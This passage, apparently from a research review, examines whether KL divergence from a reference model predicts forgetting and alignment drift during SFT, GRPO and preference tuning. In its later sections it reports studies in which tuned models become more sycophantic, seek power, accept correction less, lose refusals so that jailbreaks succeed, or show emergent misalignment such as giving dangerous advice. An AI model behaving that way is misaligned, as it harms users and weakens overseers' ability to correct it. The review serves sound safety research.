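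*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) is the closest test on chat models. A large base model writes the answer, and a small chat model supplies the next word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a set threshold. With Gemma-2-27b as the base model and Gemma-2-2b-it as the helper, the helper supplied about 5% of the tokens. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 12.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for the large chat model.

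That closes 93% of the gap, but it is a different kind of evidence from the mathematics swaps because the inserted words came from a smaller model, which scored 55.7% by itself, rather than from the tuned version of the large one. The base model's very low score also suggests that much of the gain came from getting it to answer the question at all. The chat models had been through both SFT and preference tuning, so the result can't be credited to either one alone. Fei and colleagues did not try the reverse swap.

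A test of preference tuning would need both the tuned model and the exact checkpoint from which its preference tuning began. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) shows that running such a pair together is practical. Its method runs a DPO model and its SFT starting point at every step and, among the tokens that are plausible under the DPO model, picks the one whose probability DPO raised most. This strengthens DPO's effect but doesn't show which of DPO's changes made answers better or worse.

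The test would need swaps in both directions, with controls that use random positions and the starting model's own most likely token. Some prompts should differ from the preference data, since Yuan and colleagues found far fewer changes on such prompts. Chat answers have no single correct result, so the test would need human or model judges and a correction for length, along with direct measures such as refusal rates and scores on unrelated tasks.

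Swaps into the tuned model would be especially useful for studying damage. A researcher could take a DPO model whose answers had become worse at high KL and substitute the reference model's tokens where the two models diverge most. If a few swaps per answer restored quality, the damage would lie mainly in those token choices. If quality recovered only after swaps at most positions, the damage would be spread throughout the answer, and average KL would be a better measure of it.

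## Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Tuning can make a model worse at tasks its training data don't cover. Developers can't test everything a language model can do, so they would like a measurement on the training prompts that predicts how much the model has forgotten elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes using forward KL from the starting model, averaged over prompts from the new task. Most of the evidence for and against this proposal comes from SFT and from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and the main experiments include only one preference objective.

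### Reinforcement learning and SFT at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT and GRPO, varying the learning rate and other settings. GRPO's reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and they used no KL penalty. The SFT examples were correct answers, written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming.

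A model trained harder usually learns more and forgets more, so comparing single runs would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. As models trained with GRPO became more accurate on the new task, their older abilities hardly changed. With SFT, older abilities declined, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

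### The ParityMNIST experiment

Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller task, ParityMNIST, to look for a predictor of forgetting, because training many language models to convergence would have taken too much compute. In ParityMNIST, a network is given an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer. For an image of a 4, the network is perfectly accurate whether it always answers 4, always answers 0, or gives a mixture of all five even digits.

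They pretrained a small network on ParityMNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, using 500 images from each. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. GRPO rewarded any digit with the same parity as the one in the image, while SFT needed a specific label for each image. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another picked the label at random, from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones.

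Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in forward KL fit forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting but fell on the same KL curve. In the language-model experiments, the $R^2$ was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

They fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change in the small network:

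| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

Both directions of KL predicted forgetting far better than changes in weights or activations did. The gap between the two directions is small, and the table covers only ParityMNIST, so it doesn't show which direction is the better predictor in language models.

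Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. The reinforcement learning updates looked sparse only because the 16-bit number format rounded small changes away. Training in 32-bit precision gave the same performance with no sparsity.

A high $R^2$ by itself doesn't show that KL matters. Within one method, a higher learning rate raises both KL and forgetting, which means many measures of change would correlate with forgetting to some degree. The agreement between different methods is stronger evidence, and so is an experiment that changed the SFT labels to keep KL low.

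For that experiment, they took the pretrained network's probabilities for each image, removed the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest to sum to one. If the network gave 0.3 to the digit 4 and 0.1 to each of the other four even digits, the new label would be 4 with probability 3/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. Of all perfectly accurate labels, these "oracle" labels are the closest to the pretrained network's predictions. SFT on them caused less forgetting than GRPO. SFT on labels from a GRPO-trained network matched GRPO's trade-off. In this small task, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned rather than on the algorithm.

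### SimPO and the source of the training data

GRPO differs from SFT both in training on the policy's own answers and in pushing down wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry questions:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1-0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

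1-0 Reinforce samples answers from the policy and trains on the correct ones. SimPO is a preference objective without a reference model. Its standard loss, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

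where $\gamma$ is a target for how far the chosen response should be ahead. Shenfeld and colleagues used a version without beta or the division by length, and set $\gamma$ to 1. The chosen responses were the SFT answers, and the rejected ones were wrong answers from another model.

1-0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1-0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence. For preference tuning, this suggests that forgetting depends more on where the responses come from than on whether training lowers the probability of any of them.

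The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one model and one task, and this version of SimPO is an unusual form of preference tuning. The summed log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 50 nats before training. If the wrong answer is more likely by 50 nats, the pair keeps its full weight until training has closed almost the whole gap. If the correct answer is more likely by 50 nats, the pair has almost no effect. DPO starts every pair at the same weight because it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. The comparison included neither DPO nor preference pairs sampled from the policy.

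### Why on-policy training stays close to the reference model

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B and C are correct. If the policy samples answers and keeps the correct ones, two thirds of them are B and one third are C. A policy that fits these samples exactly is always right and keeps the reference model's two-to-one ratio of B to C. Its reverse KL from the reference model is 1.20 nats, compared with 2.30 for a policy that always answers C.

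No policy that is always right can have a lower reverse KL. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers. For any policy $q$ that gives only answers in $S$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

The first term depends only on how often the reference model answers correctly. The second term is zero only when $q$ gives the correct answers the same relative probabilities as the reference model does.

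This argument concerns reverse KL, while the proposed predictor of forgetting is forward KL. Forward KL is infinite for any policy that never answers A. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, avoid the problem by comparing policies with the same success rate, below 100%. They prove that the policy that only reweights correct against incorrect answers is the closest in both directions. The table compares three policies with a success rate of 99%:

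| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted reference model | 0.010 | 0.660 | 0.330 | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| Many small gradient steps on the reward | 0.010 | 0.925 | 0.065 | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| Imitation of a teacher that always answers C | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 2.16 | 3.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the start. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

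- There are finitely many responses, and each is either right or wrong.
- The available policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising constant, and every response has some probability.
- The family contains a policy that is always right.
- Each round of training fits the correct samples exactly, or with errors whose total over all rounds is finite.

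Taken literally, the second and third assumptions conflict, because a policy that gives every response some probability will sometimes give a wrong one. The theorem therefore makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family.

The second row of the table shows why the last assumption matters. Its policy was trained by adjusting the three answers' scores directly, in very small steps. The policy samples B twice as often as C at first, so B's score rises twice as fast and its lead over C grows. The resulting policy is closer to the reference model than the imitator is, but it isn't the closest one available. SFT could also reach the first row if its teacher gave B and C in the right proportions. On-policy training therefore has an advantage over SFT with a distant teacher, but not necessarily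 over SFT with other examples.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT data contain many "confident conflicts", where the model is nearly sure of one token but the training example has another. On-policy data contain few of these, because a model rarely writes a token it considers very unlikely. Leaving the conflicting tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. This fits the forward-KL account, since lowering a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.05 adds 2.8 nats at that position.

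### Weaker relations in other language-model experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but KL predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or the number puzzle Countdown, then tested each model on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety datasets. The SFT examples came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A variant called Self-SFT used correct answers sampled from the starting model.

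For the two smallest models, they estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Each cell below gives the KL, followed by the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points:

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
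| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Over all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The rank correlation, which extreme values affect much less, was about 0.54, so Countdown's very large KL values aren't the reason the correlation is no higher.

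The table also shows that a KL that is safe on one task may not be safe on another. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing on average, while Qwen had a KL of only 3.0 after Self-SFT on general knowledge and lost 14 points. Differences in answer length could explain part of this if the KL values are summed over each response.

Self-SFT's results are surprising because its examples resemble the oracle labels. They are correct answers drawn from the starting model, so they define the closest policy to it that is always right. Yet the trained models ended up far from the starting model and forgot a great deal. Training on a fixed set of samples can therefore end far from the starting model even when the target is close to it. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current policy at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent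 at a similar accuracy. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction-following. It is worth testing whether regularly replacing the preference pairs would also reduce forgetting in preference tuning.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the relation on models that were learning new facts from documents. They measured KL per token on the training documents, which neither model had written, and compared it with forgetting in instruction-following and mathematics:

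| Model | Documents | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A positive correlation means that models with a higher KL forgot more. Each correlation is based on only six points, so its absolute value would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. These results therefore don't establish whether KL predicts forgetting.

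Adding a KL penalty to SFT on the documents gave equally mixed results. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct started with a mathematics score of 37.2%. After SFT on the news documents, it scored 23.9% without the penalty and 36.2% with it. After SFT on the biomedical documents, it scored 29.7% without the penalty and 28.2% with it.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that their reinforcement learning model kept more of its earlier abilities than their SFT model, despite a larger forward KL from the original. They suggest that it preserved more of the original's internal structure, since 68% of the attention heads that mattered for the original model's chemistry answers still mattered after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT. Their reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so its KL includes the drift from both stages.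 They also measured KL on the older tasks rather than the new one, so the result doesn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor.

In *CRAFT* (2026), the relationship appears reversed. Across 11 tasks, forgetting fell as KL on the new task rose, with a rank correlation of −0.65. This is because the method deliberately gives updates with large KL a smaller weight when merging them into the shared part of the model. KL is measured before this reduction, while forgetting depends on how much of the update the method applies.

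### What the theory derives and what it assumes

On the old task, KL and forgetting are linked almost by definition. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if forgetting means a rise in the model's prediction loss on old-task data, and the old model had learned that data's distribution exactly, then forgetting equals the forward KL from the old model to the new one on that data.

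For accuracy or another bounded reward, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to prove an upper limit:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the KL per response between the two policies on the old task, and $B$ is 1 when rewards run from 0 to 1. At 2 nats, the upper bound on the change in accuracy is 100 percentage points, so the bound excludes no possible change. Even a very large KL need not reduce accuracy.

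Both results depend on KL measured on the old task, but Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new one. KL on the new task can predict forgetting only if changes on the training prompts are linked to changes elsewhere. They found that link in their experiments but say they have no mechanism to explain it.

*Denser ≠ Better* assumes that KL divergence predicts forgetting, so its conclusion about forgetting is not independent evidence for that relation. Wang and colleagues study self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra information, such as a worked solution, and supplies a target for every token the policy writes. They derive how much further these targets can pull the policy from its starting point than reweighting would. They then explicitly assume the KL-forgetting relation to conclude that the policy forgets more.

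Their experiments suggest that on-policy data aren't always enough to prevent forgetting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, the model scored 56.4% on AIME problems with self-distillation and 44.7% with GRPO, but the self-distilled model's score fell to 34.4% by the end. The GRPO model finished above the starting model in every category. However, self-distillation used ten times GRPO's learning rate, which could account for some of the difference.

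*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) derives forgetting without assuming that KL divergence predicts it. The paper treats a model as a mixture of an old behaviour, with share $b$, and a new one. When the two behaviours never produce the same outputs, the loss for SFT on only new examples contains the term $\log\frac{1}{1-b}$. This term is 1.39 when $b$ is 0.75, 0.29 when $b$ is 0.25, and zero when $b$ is zero, so training removes the old behaviour completely. Training that minimises reverse KL keeps the old behaviour because the target distribution includes it.

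That comparison gives the reverse-KL method information that SFT lacks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) likewise notes that the result depends on the targets as well as the objectives. When Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan include old examples in the SFT data, the old behaviour keeps exactly the share it has in the data. Their model also has no prompts, so they can't use it to explain how training on one kind of prompt affects answers to another.

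Simulations by Chen and colleagues show that the result also depends on the starting policy. When it had one peak, minimising forward KL, as SFT does, preserved more of the old behaviour than minimising reverse KL. When it had two peaks, minimising reverse KL kept the old behaviour almost intact, but it also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from both peaks.

### Learning rates and larger models

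Some of the forgetting attributed to SFT may come from the training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) retested SFT in published set-ups and had difficulty reproducing the reported amount of forgetting, even when choosing settings only for accuracy on the new task. In one set-up, changing only the learning rate and batch size preserved more of the model's earlier abilities with a similar gain on the new task.

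Padmanabhan and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the news documents. Its mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% with the higher learning rate, but only to 45.2% with the lower one. The lower rate also left it with a lower score on the new facts, 36.3% instead of 40.9%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the models then fell short of the target accuracy, even with more passes through the data. These results weaken the claim that SFT necessarily causes much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They are still consistent with KL predicting forgetting, because a lower learning rate would normally reduce KL as well.

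Tests on larger models have mostly compared training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only with SFT. At every size, models lost substantial earlier ability in reaching high accuracy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from Qwen3-32B to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemma forgot across a much broader range of tasks than Qwen, while the Qwen model trained with SFT beat the reinforcement learning models on graduate-level science questions. The paper attributes the difference to how well the teacher's answers match the student's own. That fits the KL account, since learning from a related teacher should require less drift, but testing it would require measuring KL for both students at equal accuracy on the new task.

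## Drift from an aligned model during later training

Developers often keep training a model after preference tuning, for example to improve its mathematics or teach it to write out its reasoning. The reference model is then already aligned, and moving away from it can undo behaviour the developers want to keep. Refusals can disappear quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) began with models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Even with the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training, attacks on the tuned models succeeded more than 52% of the time.

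Preference tuning can also reduce refusals, as DPO did in Razin and colleagues' experiment. But the two broadest studies of drift from aligned models tested SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on a stronger model's reasoning), so their results don't apply directly to preference tuning.

### Fifteen aspects of alignment

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four Qwen and Llama chat models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics or programming problems. They used either SFT on the datasets' own solutions or GRPO with rewards for correct answers and passed tests. They then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness, sycophancy, stereotyping, accepting correction, power-seeking and following instructions.

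Each of the 60 comparisons in the table covers one model on one aspect, averaged over the two training tasks. "Equivalent" means a statistical test placed the change within 5 percentage points of zero.

| Training | Average absolute change | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.96 points | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| GRPO | 1.53 points | 3 | 47 | 10 |

After SFT, scores rose in 28 comparisons and fell in 30, with changes from −26.0 to +18.4 points. The largest effects were on safety and controllability, which in this study includes accepting correction and power-seeking. Averaging across subtasks hid some of the drift. Scores on individual subtasks changed by 8.76 points on average, and one fell by 67.6.

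All three shifts under GRPO occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it made up facts more often.

Differences in training settings could account for part of the gap between SFT and GRPO. SFT used two to four times GRPO's learning rate and more than twice as many steps. Only GRPO had a KL penalty in this comparison. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and dataset with a single seed.

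### How the drift developed

Elcock and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models. Under SFT, the most affected behaviours generally kept moving away from the original model's, at different rates. Qwen2.5-3B had lost 7.4 points on instruction-following by the first checkpoint of its mathematics training and 11.8 by the last. Sycophancy got worse early and then partly recovered. Under GRPO, most scores stayed close to their starting values throughout.

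They conclude that stopping SFT early is unlikely to prevent the drift, because much of it can appear by the time the model has learned the task. Refusals can change even faster. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five gradient steps.

The study also looked for changes in the models' activations, the vectors a network computes on the way to its output. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, the researchers collected two contrasting groups of examples and measured the distance between the groups' average activations. They divided this distance by the same distance in the original model, so a ratio below 1 means the tuned model separates the two groups less clearly.

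SFT lowered the ratio for several concepts, while GRPO largely preserved it. Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with coefficients from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to −0.95 for power-seeking. A higher ratio went with better behaviour for refusal but worse behaviour for power-seeking and sycophancy. A developer would therefore need behavioural tests to learn the sign of the correlation for each concept before using the ratio as a warning.

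Activations kept moving away from those of the original model even while some behaviours recovered. A score can therefore return to its old value without the model returning to its old state.

### Raising the KL coefficient in SFT

These correlations can't show whether limiting KL would have prevented the changes in behaviour. To test that, Elcock and colleagues added a penalty to SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

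They computed the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at each position. SFT doesn't sample from the policy, so these positions are in the training solutions, and the penalty is not the one used in RLHF. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B on both tasks with three values of beta and compared 112 scores with the original models':

| Beta | Average absolute change | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
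|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The weakest penalty made little difference, but the strongest one halved the average change. Only the penalty and the number of examples each processor handled at once differed between runs, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between SFT and GRPO. The penalty applied only to mathematics and programming text, yet it reduced changes in refusals, stereotyping and other unrelated behaviour. This supports the idea that drift on the training data is linked to drift elsewhere, a link the work on forgetting left unexplained.

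The sweep reports results by beta, not by the KL each model reached, so it doesn't show how well measured KL predicts a change in behaviour. The published results also leave out the models' scores on mathematics and programming. A strongly penalised model may have kept its old behaviour partly because it learned less of the new task.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found the same kind of drawback when they tested KL-penalised SFT. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden vulnerabilities may go on to give dangerous personal advice. A KL penalty on the training data was quite effective at preventing this spread, but it also made models learn poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required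 behaviour unlike the original model's.

### Preserving bad behaviour along with good

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model whether a change was harmful or beneficial. In the sweep, some of the improvements from ordinary SFT also shrank as beta rose.

Suppose the reference model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and tuning changes only how often it refuses. A policy that refuses 90% has a reverse KL of 0.037 nats, and so does one that refuses 68.5%. Both receive the same KL penalty, although the first is safer than the reference model and the second is more dangerous.

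The penalty is most useful when the reference model already behaves well. If the reference model is sycophantic, a larger beta will tend to keep the trained model sycophantic. Kaczér and colleagues similarly call the penalty "agnostic to the type of behavior change".

As an alternative, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to safety-related tokens during fine-tuning. This leaves the model freer to learn the task, but it still ties those tokens to the original model's choices, even when those choices are bad.

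Another way to limit drift is to add training examples of the behaviour to keep, which a KL penalty does not specify. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in safe answers to which the aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. They excluded refusals because including them had made the tuned models incoherent more often.

### KL and behaviour in reasoning models

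In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same size on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and robustness. For three reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, they also estimated the reverse KL from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by applying the K1 estimator to whole responses from each model and averaging over an evaluation's prompts.

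DeepScaleR represents GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill represents distillation, and s1.1 represents SFT on written-out reasoning. Each cell gives the KL in nats, followed by the percentage-point change in behaviour from the instruction-tuned model. The ethics figures are for short questions without worked examples.

| Prompts and behaviour | GRPO | Distillation | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics questions, refusals | 19.3 / +46.4 | 26.6 / +49.8 | 409.6 / +100.0 |
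| Ethics questions with a jailbreak, refusals | 22.6 / +33.0 | 31.8 / +41.5 | 430.4 / +99.5 |
| News questions from late 2025, refusals | 8.5 / −15.2 | 12.3 / −15.7 | 294.3 / +28.3 |
| Offensive text to continue, toxicity score | 345.7 / +11.7 | 357.4 / +11.4 | 474.2 / +28.4 |

The SFT model had the highest KL and the largest change in every row. Kini and colleagues say this supports using KL to diagnose drift in alignment, but note that their analysis can't establish that drift causes the changes.

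The evidence is weaker because one of the three models was trained from another. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the model's page on Hugging Face, gives its starting point as the DeepSeek distilled model, which came from Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listing. This helps to explain why the GRPO and distillation columns are so similar. Neither model started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so neither column measures how far that kind of training moves a model from it. After GRPO, DeepScaleR was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct than its parent was on every set of prompts.

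KL values from different prompts are also hard to compare. The GRPO model had a KL of 346 nats and a 12-point rise in toxicity on the offensive text, but a KL of only 19 nats and a 46-point rise in refusals on the ethics questions. Response length probably contributes to the difference in KL, since the toxicity prompts asked for about 150 words and the ethics prompts for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong".

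The news questions are the clearest case in which KL did not indicate the direction of change. They covered events after the models' training data ended, so Kini and colleagues treated refusing to answer as the better response. Only the model with a high KL improved by this measure, refusing more often than before, while the two with a low KL refused less often.

The SFT model refused 59% of questions from 2023, which it should have been able to answer, and 57% of those from 2025, so it had not learned to recognise questions beyond its knowledge. The original model had refused 15% and 29%, a rate 14 points higher for the 2025 questions. That gap shrank to 2 points in the GRPO model and 4 in the distilled model. All three trained models largely lost the ability to distinguish the two kinds of question, even though their KL divergences differed by a factor of up to 35.

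When the prompt included five worked examples, the SFT model stopped refusing short ethics questions, so some of its apparent refusals may have been failures to give a verdict in the required form. Its accuracy with those examples was 36.9%, compared with 59.3% for the original model. The other two models refused 65% and 75% of the questions with the same examples. Without examples, the GRPO model was slightly more accurate than the original on the questions it answered, at 72% against 68%, so its drift wasn't entirely harmful.

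The direction of change can also depend on the model's size. Distillation raised the toxicity score on neutral prompts from 11.9% to 23.3% at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the distilled model scored lower than the instruction-tuned one (15.7% versus 32.6%).

### Splitting KL between reasoning and answer

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning text $z$ and then an answer $y$. The probability of the whole output is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the answer given that reasoning. Taking logarithms splits the log-ratio into two parts:

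$$\log\frac{\pi(z,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,z)}$$

Averaging over outputs sampled from the policy gives the split that Kini and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

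The first term measures how much the reasoning has changed. The second measures how differently the two models answer given the same reasoning, averaged over reasoning sampled from the policy.

Kini and colleagues argue that the first term can make the total large by itself, because reasoning is usually much longer than an answer. At 0.1 nats per token, 3,000 tokens of reasoning contribute 300 nats and a 20-token answer contributes 2. They report only the total for each model, not how much came from the reasoning and how much from the answer.

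Knowing both parts would still not reveal what happened to the answers. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with one of two reasoning texts. The reference model writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Consider three ways in which tuning might change it:

- **Case 1:** The policy writes the first text only 20% of the time. Both models refuse 95% of the time after the first text and 10% of the time after the second.
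- **Case 2:** The policy's reasoning changes in the same way, but both models refuse 95% of the time after either text.
- **Case 3:** The policy's reasoning stays the same. After the first text, its refusal rate falls from 95% to 30%, while after the second it stays at 10%.

| | KL from reasoning | KL from answer | Reference model's refusals | Policy's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1.36 | 0 | 86.5% | 27% |
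| Case 2 | 1.36 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Case 3 | 0 | 1.35 | 86.5% | 28% |

In the first two cases, the KL from reasoning is $0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.1}$, or 1.36 nats. Both cases have the same total KL and the same two parts, but refusals collapse in one and don't change in the other. When the answer term is zero, the two models would answer alike after the same reasoning, but users can still get different answers than before because the reasoning has changed.

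A researcher can measure the change that users see by comparing only the models' answers, without their reasoning. In this example, the KL between the two models' rates of refusing and complying is 0.92 nats in the first case and zero in the second. Real answers are harder to compare this way, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every reasoning text that could lead to it. It is simpler to sample answers from both models and count the refusals.

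### Size and direction

KL can track the size of a behavioural change when the starting model and the kind of change stay the same. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested six adapters (sets of weight changes) for one base model, three trained towards secure behaviour and three towards failure. The researchers scaled each adapter in the direction that made failures more common. Equal scaling produced very different failure rates, but when these were plotted against KL, the six curves roughly lined up over a 10,000-fold range. The researchers chose the direction beforehand, so the result doesn't show that KL could have identified that direction.

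A high KL can be the aim of training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to be safer and reports that their KL from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but is low on general prompts. The paper interprets this as a sign that safety training changed more than the first few tokens. An alarm triggered by high KL on safety prompts would go off both for these models and for one that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

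A very low KL is more informative than a high one. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL on a set of harmful prompts is below 0.005 nats per response, the refusal rate on those prompts can't have changed by more than 5 percentage points. Every value that Kini and colleagues report is too high for this bound to rule out a change of any size.

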